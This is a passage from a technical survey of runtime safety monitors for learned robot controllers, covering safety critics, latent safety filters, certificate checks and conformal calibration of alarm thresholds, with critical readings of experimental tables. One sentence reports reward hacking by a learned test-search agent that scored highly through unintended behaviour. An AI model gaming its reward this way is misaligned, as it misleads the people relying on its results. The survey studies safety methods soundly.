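The average lead time was 8.2 steps, or 410 milliseconds. That is ample for a filter that computes its correction in 2.8 milliseconds, but hardly enough for a person to see what is wrong. The paper's appendix gives a lead time of only 23 milliseconds, less than half a control step, and does not explain the difference. Since the recoveries worked on the real arm, the useful warning time was probably closer to 410 milliseconds.

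The size of the reading is less reliable than its sign. Ahmed and Begum report an expected calibration error of 0.37, which is the average gap between the predicted chance of an outcome and how often it actually happens. This is large on a scale from 0 to 1, though they call it reasonable. If the monitor gave a group of states a 60% chance of success, an error of that size would mean that 97% or 23% of them succeeded. A Q of 0.3 therefore cannot be read as any particular probability.

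### How much foresight the critic adds

Ahmed and Begum compared four signals on 480 recorded candy runs. Ensemble disagreement is the spread between the actions that five separately trained controllers propose. The learned barrier function is a network of the same design as Q, trained only to classify single steps as safe or unsafe.

| Signal | AUROC per step | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|
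| Ensemble disagreement | 0.525 | 0% |
| Learned barrier function | 0.987 | 6.9% |
| Immediate margin h | 0.999 | not applicable |
| TAIL-Safe's Q | 0.999 | 100% |

The immediate margin h, which involves no prediction, ranked the steps as well as Q did. Q's advantage appeared in what Ahmed and Begum call deceptive states, where h is positive but the run later fails. There, the distance between the average readings for safe and unsafe cases, in units of the readings' spread, was 0.93 for Q and 0.29 for h. If the readings follow normal distributions with equal spread, those distances correspond to AUROCs of about 0.74 and 0.58. The critic helps detect failures that require foresight, but its accuracy on them is far below 0.999.

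The near-perfect AUROCs are also partly due to the labels. In the set of 270 runs, 18,844 of the 26,977 steps are labeled unsafe, although only 118 runs failed. If all the unsafe steps were in failed runs, those runs would average about 160 unsafe steps each, but according to the paper, its tasks are only 80 to 120 steps long. Many of the unsafe labels are therefore probably in successful runs, where they can only reflect a dip in h. A signal that reproduces h will score well on these labels whether or not it predicts real failures.

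The runs used to train WeightNet and the runs used to test it have the same number of successes and the same number of failures, so they may well be the same runs, although the paper says its calibration figures come from held-out data. The recovery column has a related weakness, since a recovery counted as successful if Ahmed and Begum's own "oracle" Q rated the new action safe.

None of the three scores accounts for an object's weight or how slippery its wrapper is. Two candies that look alike would get the same scores before the gripper closes, even if one of them will slip out. The critic also learns from how each run ended, but this can help only if the camera image or the arm's readings differ between the two cases.

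### Latent safety filters

TAIL-Safe requires a designer to say in advance what makes a run go well. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced the latent safety filter, a method for failures that are easy to recognise in a picture but hard to define, such as spilling the contents of a bag.

The encoder takes camera images and arm readings as input, and the world model learns from recorded runs. People label the images that show a failure, and a classifier learns from these labels to output a margin that is negative when the latent state looks like a failure. A safety critic and a fallback controller then train on imagined runs, sequences of latent states that the world model generates without moving the robot. The critic learns the discounted safety value assuming the best available action rather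 than the controller's own, so it estimates the rescue value.

Before each action, the filter predicts the next latent state and looks up its value. If the value is at or below the threshold, the fallback controller takes over. The task controller can be a person steering the arm remotely.

On a simulated car problem simple enough to solve exactly, the filter reached an F1 score of 0.982, where 1 means no missed cases and no false positives. This was comparable to the score of a filter trained on the car's true position and heading. The real arm had to pick up an opened bag of Skittles without spilling any. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy's project page (2025) shows the filter also working with bags of other colours and against other backgrounds, without further training.

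One or two Skittles sometimes fell out despite the filter, and the spills were worse when neither camera could see the bag's open end. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy attribute much of this to the cameras, which cannot show where the Skittles lie inside the bag. In simulation, they attribute occasional unsafe actions to the world model mispredicting what an action would do. More training data may improve the world model, but the cameras still won't show the inside of the bag. Uncertainty-aware filters address only unreliable predictions, by steering the robot away from states where the world model's predictions are uncertain.

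Mootz and colleagues distinguish three designs by where each uses the safety labels. A designer can train a classifier on top of a finished world model, include the labels in the world model's training, or train a separate encoder on the labels alone. The first is the easiest to add, but it cannot use information that the world model's encoder has discarded.

Some critics use information that is available in training but not on the real robot. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), the critic for a robot hand receives privileged state information, while the fallback controller receives only what the robot can observe. The fallback controller can therefore run on the real hand, but the critic's value could not serve as an alarm there unless something else estimated the missing variables.

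### Constraints chosen at run time

A filter that relies on a classifier handles only one kind of failure. AnySafe, by Agrawal and colleagues, replaces the classifier with a score for how similar the present situation is to a user's picture of the situation to avoid. A learned projection reduces the latent states of both to features relevant to failure, such as the positions of objects, and the margin falls as these features become more alike. During training, randomly chosen images from the recorded data replace the user's picture, so one critic learns to handle many constraints.

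Agrawal and colleagues checked the critic against exact solutions for a simulated car and 50 different pictures. It rated 8.2% of the unsafe states as safe. The paper calls this its false positive rate, which matches its other figures only if "positive" means safe. Without the learned projection, the rate was 48%. A comparison filter that used the car's true state instead of images rated 5.0% of unsafe states as safe, so much of the error probably comes from learning the value function. Agrawal and colleagues calibrated only the similarity score, setting it to recognise 99.5% of failures.

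Another of their tests shows that features can be enough to determine the current margin but not to predict future margins. They gave the critic and the fallback controller only the projected features, which keep the car's position but drop its heading. Position determines whether the car is in the forbidden area now, but whether it will enter depends on its heading. From states that were truly safe, the fallback controller kept the car out of the area in 50.4% of runs, compared with 92.4% when it had the full latent state.

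In AnySafe, a person controlled a real robot arm to sweep chocolates with a brush towards an area that a picture marked as forbidden. AnySafe recorded 30 of these runs and replayed the same commands with its filter on. With the filter, the chocolates were too close to the area in fewer than 2% of recorded states. Three ordinary latent filters, each trained for one fixed area, could not cover arbitrary areas. When the forbidden area lay between two of the areas they were trained for, none of them detected the danger, but AnySafe's filter did.

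AnySafe has only worked with pictures like those in the world model's training data, and its projection needs labels for how far apart objects are, not just for whether a failure has happened. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) works toward constraints expressed in words instead of pictures.

### Preventing failures without stopping the task

A filter that switches to a fallback controller can avoid a spill by never lifting the bag. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) traces this behaviour partly to the value estimate. A classifier's margin jumps at the edge of the failure region and is nearly flat elsewhere, so a critic trained on it rates almost all actions as equally safe until just before a failure. An alarm based on the critic's estimates would therefore give little advance warning. The critic also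 trains mostly on the fallback controller's cautious actions, so its estimates for the task controller's actions are poor.

LatentCBF changes how both the margin and the critic are trained. The margin is trained on the same yes-or-no labels as before, but a penalty on steep slopes makes it change gradually between safe and failed examples. In simulation, this reduced the largest jump in a run from 1.2 to 0.17 without making the classification worse. Half of the imagined runs used to train the critic now come from the task controller. When the critic was trained without those runs, the real arm moved erratically and spilled in 20% of trials in a test with a fixed unsafe lift.

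Nakamura and colleagues support the smoother margin with a theorem. If L is the steepest slope of the margin, and one step of the system can stretch the distance between two states by at most a factor F, then the slope of the value is at most

L · max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γF) }

provided that γF is below 1. At γ = 0.99 and F = 1.005 the value can be about twice as steep as the margin. The condition is demanding, because at this γ it requires F to be below 1.0101. The paper takes the theorem to mean that a smooth value needs a smooth margin, but an upper limit shows only that a smooth margin is sufficient. The evidence that a steep margin causes trouble comes from the experiments.

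At each step, LatentCBF scores many candidate actions and keeps those whose safety value is at least a set fraction of the safest available action's value. From these, it picks the one closest to the task controller's proposal. For example, if the safest action has a value of 1.0 and the designer requires 85% of it, any action with a value of at least 0.85 qualifies, ignoring a small allowance for error. Scoring 7,600 candidates takes about 10 milliseconds.

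The hardware test used the bag of Skittles and a task controller deliberately trained on both safe and unsafe demonstrations. Each filter had 20 runs from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching filter | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without the smooth margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

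The switching filter prevented spills in all 60 runs but replaced them with stalls, so it completed no more tasks than the unfiltered controller. Its warnings came early enough, so the fault was in how it responded to them. LatentCBF still stalled in 60% of runs from one of the three starting positions, because its corrections sometimes moved the arm into situations that the task controller had never learned to handle.

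From another starting position, the controller always succeeded, both without a filter and with each of the filters. This is the closest the experiment comes to a test for false alarms, but it covers only 20 runs per filter and would not reveal unnecessary corrections that did no harm.

### Signals from the controller's own behaviour

Several rival monitors need no value estimate. One of them, ensemble disagreement, relies on separately trained controllers proposing different actions when they are likely to fail. In Ahmed and Begum's test it was barely better than guessing, because the five controllers tended to propose the same wrong action. The test covered only one task and five copies of one design, but the result is plausible because controllers that learn from the same demonstrations can have the same gaps.

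Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built Sentinel, a monitor that checks for changes of plan. Their controller plans several actions ahead, carries out the first few and plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. Each plan is partly random, so Sentinel samples many plans at each step and measures how much the distributions from consecutive steps differ over the overlap. It adds up these differences during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of totals from successful runs.

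A controller can also fail while acting consistently, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. Sentinel therefore also sends video of the run and a description of the task to a vision-language model, which judges whether the robot is making progress. In simulated tasks where most failures were of this kind, the consistency check alone found 44% of them, and the two methods together found 93%.

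Agia and colleagues also ran 20 real-world trials in which a mobile robot pushed a chair, and the controller failed in 10. The table includes a simpler signal, the spread among the actions the controller samples.

| Signal | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of sampled actions | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10.7 s |
| Consistency check | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
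| Vision-language model (GPT-4o) | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Sentinel (both checks) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

The consistency check's threshold was based on only ten successful runs. Even if the threshold were the highest of those ten totals, a new successful run would have a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of exceeding it, so ten runs are too few to keep the false alarm rate to 5%.

Sentinel has the practical advantage of needing no examples of failure, and so no digital twin or labelled spills. However, Agia and colleagues designed it to detect failures as they occur, not before. The times in the table are measured from the start of the trial, so they don't show how much time remained to prevent a failure. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer a query, which is fast enough to notice that a robot has stalled but too slow to stop a collision. A newer model might answer faster or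 judge better, but these trials don't show by how much.

In their simulations, treating unfamiliar scenes as dangerous also led to false alarms. When the boxes differed from those in the demonstrations, the controller still closed the box in 41% of runs, but three detectors that compared the scene with familiar ones raised an alarm in every run. TAIL-Safe's recognizability score makes the same type of comparison, though WeightNet can give it less weight when the other scores are good.

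### Comparisons nobody has made

Ahmed and Begum leave a comparison of TAIL-Safe with latent safety filters and Sentinel-style detectors to future work. The published results can't be compared directly because each team used its own robot task, controller and definition of failure. Sentinel's consistency check would need changes to run on TAIL-Safe's controller, which always proposes the same action in the same state. Ahmed and Begum sketch two extensions of TAIL-Safe to controllers that choose actions at random, but report no robot results for such controllers.

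The robot trials also lack a more basic measurement of how early and how accurately the alarms predict failure. AnySafe and LatentCBF ran as filters in their trials, so the results don't show which alarms were necessary. Ahmed and Begum ran their real arm 100 times without the filter, and most of those runs failed. Recording Q during these runs would have given lead times and counts of missed failures and false alarms for the real arm, but the paper reports these figures only for its recorded datasets.

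In all these trials, failures were visible on camera once they had happened, and warning signs were usually visible beforehand. The main exception was the Skittles hidden inside the bag, which also gave the first latent filter trouble. Robot experiments with wax and rice test hidden hazards more directly.

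## Formal checks and statistical calibration of the alarm

Nobody proved that the value estimates in the robot trials were correct, and AnySafe had to assume that their errors were small. Engineers can instead check whether an estimate satisfies the inequalities that a correct one would. They can also accept that the estimate has errors, measure them on recorded failures, and set the alarm threshold to account for them.

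### Checking a certificate along the path

Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, monitor a barrier function B that a neural network learned together with the controller. B proves the system safe if it is at least zero in every starting state, is negative in every unsafe state and, wherever it is at least zero, satisfies

dB/dt + B ≥ 0

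Training penalises violations only at the states it samples, so the trained network may violate these conditions elsewhere. The certificate monitor, CertPM, checks the conditions at each state the system visits. It needs no model of the system because it estimates dB/dt from the change in B between two observations, which were a tenth of a second apart in the experiments.

For the car that brakes at 2 m/s², the safety value d − v²/4 can serve as B. If the car holds 6 m/s, B falls by 6 m every second, so the inequality fails once B drops below 6, which happens 15 m from the wall. The car can still stop if it starts braking fully at 9 m, so the alarm comes one second before it has to. The same alarm would go off for a car that was already going to brake at 12 m.

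A second monitor, PredPM, estimates how soon the system could reach an unsafe state or break one of the conditions, given a limit on its acceleration. Yu and colleagues tested both monitors on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. Before any repair, the drone spent 94% of its time outside the unsafe region, but the inequality held only 45% of the time. An alarm tied to the inequality would have been on for more than half of the flight, mostly while the drone was safe. A broken certificate means the proof has failed, which is much weaker evidence of danger than a predicted collision.

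After the researchers retrained the controller and certificate on the states CertPM flagged, the drone was safe 99.1% of the time, compared with 96.6% when they used only states where a violation had already occurred. They did not count missed failures or false alarms, and their evidence that PredPM warns in advance comes from a few plotted runs.

CertPM can detect a violated condition only once the system has reached a state where it fails. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that checks slightly further ahead. It computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a short horizon, such as the time needed to stop a vehicle, and tries to prove that the conditions hold throughout that region. This takes far less computation than checking every possible state. With 100 grid points per dimension,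 a six-dimensional system has 10¹² points to check, while a single path has about 100. The guarantee holds if the region contains the system's actual path and each proof finishes before the next observation. False alarms remain possible because a proof can fail at a state the system would never have visited.

### When chance affects the path

In a system with random disturbances, a single bad step is weak evidence. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* uses a barrier with the opposite sign, where B is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. The certificate requires only that the expected next value of B be no higher than the present one. The monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1, and after each step it multiplies the score by

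1 + λ·(change in B)

λ is chosen before the step and must be small enough that the factor cannot become negative. If the certificate is valid, the score does not grow on average, and the probability that it reaches 1/α during a run is at most α. For a 5% limit, the alarm goes off at a score of 20.

Here a false alarm means an alarm while the certificate is valid, whether or not a violation follows. The test can also be slow. If λ is 1/B, the largest safe value when the monitor knows only that B cannot go below zero, the score is the current B divided by its starting value. In a run that starts at B = 0.05, the score reaches 20 only when B reaches 1, the level that marks unsafe states. The paper therefore describes its alarm as evidence against the certificate, not as a prediction of danger. Designers can speed up detection by lowering the alarm boundary early in a run, but this raises the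 bound on false alarms.

### Searching for failures before deployment

Runtime checks cover only the runs that happen. An engineer can also search in advance for counterexamples, which are starting states from which the controller breaks the constraint. A safety critic can score thousands of starting states with little computation, so the simulator needs to run only those with the worst predicted outcomes. A state counts as a counterexample only if the simulated run violates the constraint, so every counterexample is real to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

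*Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2022) uses learned values in a similar way. Its search begins in the least detailed simulator and adjusts the reward to steer away from trajectories it has already sampled often enough. Without such pressure, a search may keep finding the same failure. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) trained a search to expose flaws in a mobile robot's collision avoidance and reported that the test conditions it produced varied too little. They also found reward hacking, in which the search earns a high score through behaviour the test was not meant to reward.

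A search that finds no counterexample proves the controller safe only if the method is guaranteed to find one whenever the controller is unsafe. Boetius and Leue call such a method a verifier and distinguish it from a falsifier, which reports only genuine counterexamples but may miss some. Even a verifier's proof covers only the modelled system, the listed starting states and the chosen time horizon.

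When a critic-guided falsifier finds no failures, that is especially weak evidence that a monitor using the same critic is reliable. Wherever the critic wrongly predicts a safe outcome, the search runs no simulations and the monitor raises no alarm. Testing from random starting states avoids this bias. If 1,000 of them produce no failure, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. A guided search finds rare failures faster but doesn't bound the failure rate, so it makes sense to run both.

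When Boetius and Leue retrain the critic together with the controller, they require the critic to give every counterexample a negative value. They point out that the retraining can loop forever if the critic forgets the original failures and the controller returns to its original behaviour. Keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data prevents this loop, though they report no experiments.

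### A threshold from 99 failures

Conformal prediction chooses the alarm threshold from data without changing the value estimate. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, apply it to warning systems that should miss no more than a chosen share of failures.

Suppose an engineer has 99 recorded failures that the critic was not trained on, and wants to miss at most 5% of new ones. She notes the risk score before each failure and sorts the scores. If the lowest six are 0.08, 0.11, 0.19, 0.22, 0.31 and 0.34, she sets the threshold at the fifth, 0.31, and the monitor raises an alarm for any score at or above that.

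If a hundredth failure comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the five lowest places, so the probability of a miss is at most 5 in 100. Using the sixth-lowest score as the threshold would raise this bound to 6 in 100.

With 19 failures, the threshold for a 5% target is the lowest score, and with fewer, the guarantee holds only if the alarm is raised every time. Luo and colleagues find that about 30 failures are enough in practice for a 5% target. They tested the method on a robotic grasping system and on two sets of real driving data, where a model predicted how close other vehicles would come. The share of missed failures stayed within the limit, and the false-alarm rate was below 1% in many tests.

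The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 99 old failures and the new one is equally likely. This holds for separate runs of the same controller under the same conditions, but not for 99 camera frames from one crash, which are nearly copies of each other. A monitor that checks every step should therefore be calibrated with one score per run, the highest that occurred before the violation. Using only scores from at least two seconds before the violation would extend the guarantee to alarms raised at least that early.

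### What the 5% covers

The bound is marginal, so it holds on average over possible calibration sets and new failures. With any particular set of 99 failures, the true miss rate may exceed the bound. If the scores have no ties, about one set in ten produces a threshold that misses more than 8% of new failures.

A stronger guarantee, with 95% confidence for the threshold in use, needs more data. Luo and colleagues' formula calls for about 600 failures for a 5% limit. That seems pessimistic for a threshold fixed in advance, since catching 59 failures out of 59 would be enough. They also note that misses may be correlated. This matters little to a driver who will face one dangerous situation in a lifetime, but a company with thousands of cars could see many misses at once. They found little correlation in their driving data.

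The average also pools all kinds of failure. If 96% of failures are spills and 4% are collisions, a monitor that catches every spill and misses every collision meets the 5% target.

The engineer set the threshold without looking at safe runs, so the bound cannot limit false alarms. A score unrelated to danger also satisfies the bound, but then 95% of safe runs set off the alarm. Calibration therefore cannot make up for missing features. Suppose one failure in five has a cause that the features leave out, and these failures score like safe runs. Even if the monitor catches all the other failures, it must catch three quarters of these to keep misses to 5%. That requires a threshold low enough to raise an alarm in about three quarters of safe runs.

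The rate of missed failures in service also depends on how often the system fails. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the probability that a run becomes unsafe without a warning by multiplying the miss rate by the share of runs that become unsafe. If 20% of runs become unsafe and the monitor misses 5% of those, 1% of all runs become unsafe without a warning. A person decides which states count as unsafe in that work, so the guarantee applies to situations in which that person would have raised an alarm.

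Many robot monitors use the opposite calibration because their designers have plenty of successful runs and few failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) both set thresholds from successful runs. The resulting guarantee limits false alarms, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would also satisfy it.

### When the controller or its surroundings change

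Even improving the controller can violate the assumption. Suppose retraining eliminates the 80 highest-scoring of the 99 failures, which were the easiest to detect, and leaves the other 19 as common as before. Four of those 19 scored below the threshold, so the miss rate rises to about 21%, although the system is safer and the monitor misses no more failures than before.

A change in the environment can be more dangerous. On a dry road, cars that start braking 10 m from the wall crash only above 6.3 m/s, so a monitor that uses speed as its risk score might have a threshold of 6.4 m/s. On a wet road that allows braking at only 1.5 m/s², cars crash from about 5.5 m/s, and the monitor misses every crash between 5.5 and 6.4 m/s. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists less obvious changes, including hardware wear, sensor drift and shifts in operators'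 habits, and concludes that guarantees from calibration data do not strictly hold after deployment.

Luo and colleagues propose recalibrating the alarm, which requires only a few dozen failures. But those failures must first occur under the new conditions, at least in a simulator.

### Adaptive calibration in ACoFi

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the calibration while the system runs and does not assume exchangeability. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) use it in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* to set the switching threshold of a latent safety filter, a method they call ACoFi.

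After each step, ACoFi compares the critic's estimate for the action just taken with the training target, which it can now compute from the next latent state. If the estimate was higher than the target, ACoFi records the difference as the critic's overestimate. From past overestimates it sets an allowance q, chosen so that a share 1 − αₜ of them were no larger. If the latest overestimate exceeds the allowance, the step counts as an error. The share then changes according to

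αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ·(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, α is the target error rate and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers αₜ by 0.04, which tends to enlarge the allowance, and a step without an error raises it by 0.01.

The task controller keeps control only while the estimated value of its proposed action exceeds

q + γ·m + (1 − γ)·l

where l is the present margin and m is the smallest safety value the designer will accept. Otherwise the fallback controller acts. With γ = 0.98, m = 0.1, l = 5 and q = 0.4, the threshold is about 0.6. A fixed filter with its threshold at 0.1 would allow an action valued at 0.5, but ACoFi would not. After too many errors, q becomes infinite and the fallback takes over whatever the estimate is.

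Over a long run, the share of errors approaches α, however the conditions change. If αₜ starts at 0.2, then after T steps the share is within 17/T of 20%, which is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 17 points after 100. The guarantee is not useful for an emergency that lasts 20 steps, because all 20 could be errors while the long-run share stays within the bound.

Huriot and colleagues first tested ACoFi on a simulated car that steers around two obstacles using overhead images. They added random changes to its speed or steering that were absent from training. The table gives the average number of steps, out of about 600 per run, in which the learned safety value was too low.

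| Conditions | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

ACoFi used the fallback for 22 to 26 steps per run, compared with 10 to 18 for the fixed threshold, and every run still reached all its goals.

In CarGoal, a harder driving task, runs lasted 1,000 steps. The unfiltered controller spent 287 steps in states the critic rated unsafe, compared with 140 for the fixed filter and 36 for ACoFi at α = 0.2. But the unfiltered car reached 5.9 goals per run, while the car reached only about 1.2 with either filter. Reducing ACoFi's α to 0.1 cut unsafe steps to 20 and goals to 0.8.

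All these counts use the learned value that ACoFi also uses to make its decisions, so they do not measure how many collisions ACoFi prevented. The guarantee has the same limitation because ACoFi checks the critic against a target that includes the critic's own estimate for the next state. A critic that is wrong in a consistent way therefore produces few errors in this check.

### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

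The usual latent safety filter trains on futures that a world model generates, which can be wrong where the model has little data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a car drives into a forbidden area that was missing from the training data. The world model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place, so a critic trained on its predictions would learn that entering the area is harmless.

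Their filter, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and uses their disagreement, u, as a measure of unfamiliarity. Each network also predicts how noisy the outcome will be, and UNISafe subtracts this noise from the total uncertainty. The critic then trains on the margin

min{ l(z), κ·(u₀ − u) }

where κ is a positive scaling constant. The margin is negative if the latent state looks like a failure or if u exceeds the limit u₀. Because the critic predicts future margins, it learns to avoid actions that lead to unfamiliar states later on, as well as those that are unfamiliar now.

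Conformal calibration on familiar runs sets the threshold u₀, which limits how often the filter flags familiar situations as unfamiliar. It does not bound how many dangerous situations the filter misses. In a test where the training data contained no failures, the calibrated filter detected 95% of unsafe states. Raising u₀ by 0.3 reduced this to 43%.

Seo and colleagues also simulated a robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The version labelled "total uncertainty" measures how much the networks' average predictions differ.

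| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe offers the best balance, though it replaced the task controller's action in 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter. In Jenga tests on a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had toppled the tower, and the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the ordinary filter.

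Huriot and colleagues object that UNISafe may keep a robot out of new situations that are safe. It can also be overconfident, because networks trained on the same data may make the same wrong prediction. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even in familiar states. UNISafe also subtracts noise from its uncertainty score. If the latent state leaves out a variable, that variable's effects look like noise, so UNISafe subtracts the uncertainty they cause as well.

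### Calibrating on observed prediction errors

The filter in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses a more direct signal, the distance at each step between the latent state that the world model predicted and the one that the encoder computes from the new observation. Adaptive conformal inference turns the history of these distances into a radius. The filter then searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds.

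If the world model predicts a value of 0.5 but a state within the radius has a value of 0.1, the filter uses 0.1. This is below the threshold of 0.15 used in the simulations, so the filter hands control to the fallback. The radius shrinks when predictions are accurate and grows when they are not, up to a limit set from calibration runs. It starts at that limit because there are no prediction errors yet from which to adjust it.

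The theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the simulated arm, there is a 95% chance that this happens in at most a fraction 0.30 + 17/T of the steps in a run of T steps. With the settings for the real arm, the limit rises to 0.45 + 17/T and holds with a probability of only 75%. Both limits assume that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts taking recovery actions that the calibration runs lack. Most of the evidence for the method therefore comes from its experiments.

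In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it travelled 1.5 times as fast as in training. The prediction error rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle. ACoFi's measured overestimate stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the critic's estimate matched its own mistaken target. UNISafe's networks also kept giving similar predictions. The car collided under both ACoFi and UNISafe.

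Results were more mixed when a simulated arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under ordinary conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. When they changed the model's time step or delayed its observations, their filter had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had fewer failures. This was partly because UNISafe repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar and stalled.

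The hardware test used an arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings in each of three conditions with each of four filters, 480 runs in all. Under ordinary conditions, every filter prevented a substantial number of the failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, ACoFi and the ordinary latent filter prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. When observations were delayed by ten steps, or two thirds of a second, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. The new filter's search takes about 40 milliseconds per step, more than twice as long as the other filters take but within the 67 milliseconds available.

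Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive because the radius can grow only after the world model has made a visible mistake. If the first mistake is the accident, the warning comes too late. The error also reflects only the information the encoder keeps. With the cartpole encoder that recorded only the pole's motion, for example, this filter would use the same radius wherever the cart was on the track.

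## Experiments that remove the information a failure depends on

In most of the robot trials, an approaching failure was visible on camera. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, built tasks where camera images did not reveal the failure in advance. They trained latent safety filters that differed only in their sensors, so a difference in behaviour would suggest that the missing reading, rather than a poor fit, was the cause.

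Their paper separates two kinds of missing information. In an estimation gap, the latent state does not show whether the constraint holds now. For example, an overheated pan can look the same as a warm one. In a prediction gap, the latent state shows a failure that has happened but not one that is about to happen. For example, if a bottle's contents are hidden, the latent state shows that rice has spilled but not that it is about to.

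### Hot plates and an opaque bottle

Kim and colleagues began with a simulated vehicle that heats up on a hot plate and cools down elsewhere. Its heat, on a scale from 0 to 1, must stay below 0.8. An infrared camera shows the heat as brightness, but an ordinary camera shows scorching only after the vehicle has left the plate.

When the vehicle started cool and stationary on the plate, the filter with both cameras drove it off in time, but the image-only filter kept it there. In the image-only filter's training images, every visibly burnt vehicle was off the plate, so driving off appeared to cause the failure. Its fallback controller therefore learned to stay on the plate, where the vehicle overheated without the images showing it.

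Ordinary test scores barely showed this. On runs with random actions, the image-only model classified current states with an F1 score of 0.914, compared with 0.981 for the model with both cameras, and it rated only about 5% of the unsafe states as safe. The image-only model probably scored well because random driving takes many vehicles off the plate, where the images do show the damage.

In the hardware version, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate. The task controller kept the pan there, and the filter had to lift it before the wax overheated. The training data came from 180 runs in which a person steered the arm up and down. Failures were labelled automatically from the brightness of the wax in the infrared image. In 20 trials, the filter with both cameras lifted the pan every time. The image-only filter lifted it in three trials and left it on the hot plate in the other 17 (85%).

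The rice task tests a prediction gap. An arm tilts an opaque bottle that may be full or empty. Spilled grains are easy to see on the table, but an ordinary camera cannot show beforehand whether the bottle contains rice. A touch sensor supplies some of that information. The filter in this task uses no value estimate. For each batch of 16 actions that the task controller proposes, the world model predicts the outcome, a classifier assigns each predicted frame a probability of spilling, and the filter uses the highest probability.

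Kim and colleagues recorded 50 spills from a full bottle. For many of the action sequences that caused these spills, the image-only model predicted a lower spill probability than the model with touch. Yet on a general test set, the two models had almost the same F1 score, 0.988 for images only and 0.991 with touch. Based on the published rates, they disagreed on only about 1% of the samples, and the model with touch was right in three quarters of those.

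### How much an image reveals about danger

A linear probe tests what an encoder's output contains. The researcher freezes the encoder and fits a weighted sum of its outputs to predict the safety label. If this simple function predicts the label well, the output contains the relevant information in a form that is easy to use.

Kim and colleagues use the probe to estimate mutual information, the amount by which an observation X reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

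I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The entropy H(Y) measures uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation, and H(Y|X) measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Their difference is the mutual information, and dividing it by H(Y) gives the fraction of the uncertainty that the observation removes, from 0 to 1. The exact value of H(Y|X) is unknown, but the probe's average log loss (the penalty for giving a low probability to the actual outcome) is at least as large. Subtracting that loss from H(Y) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

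| Sensors | Wax: share of uncertainty removed | Wax: accuracy | Vehicle: share removed | Vehicle: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.182 | 0.864 |
| Infrared camera | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.909 | 0.982 |
| Both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.903 | 0.981 |

The ordinary camera removes only about a fifth of the uncertainty about whether the wax is too hot, compared with four fifths for infrared. Their accuracies, 0.870 and 0.969, make this difference look smaller.

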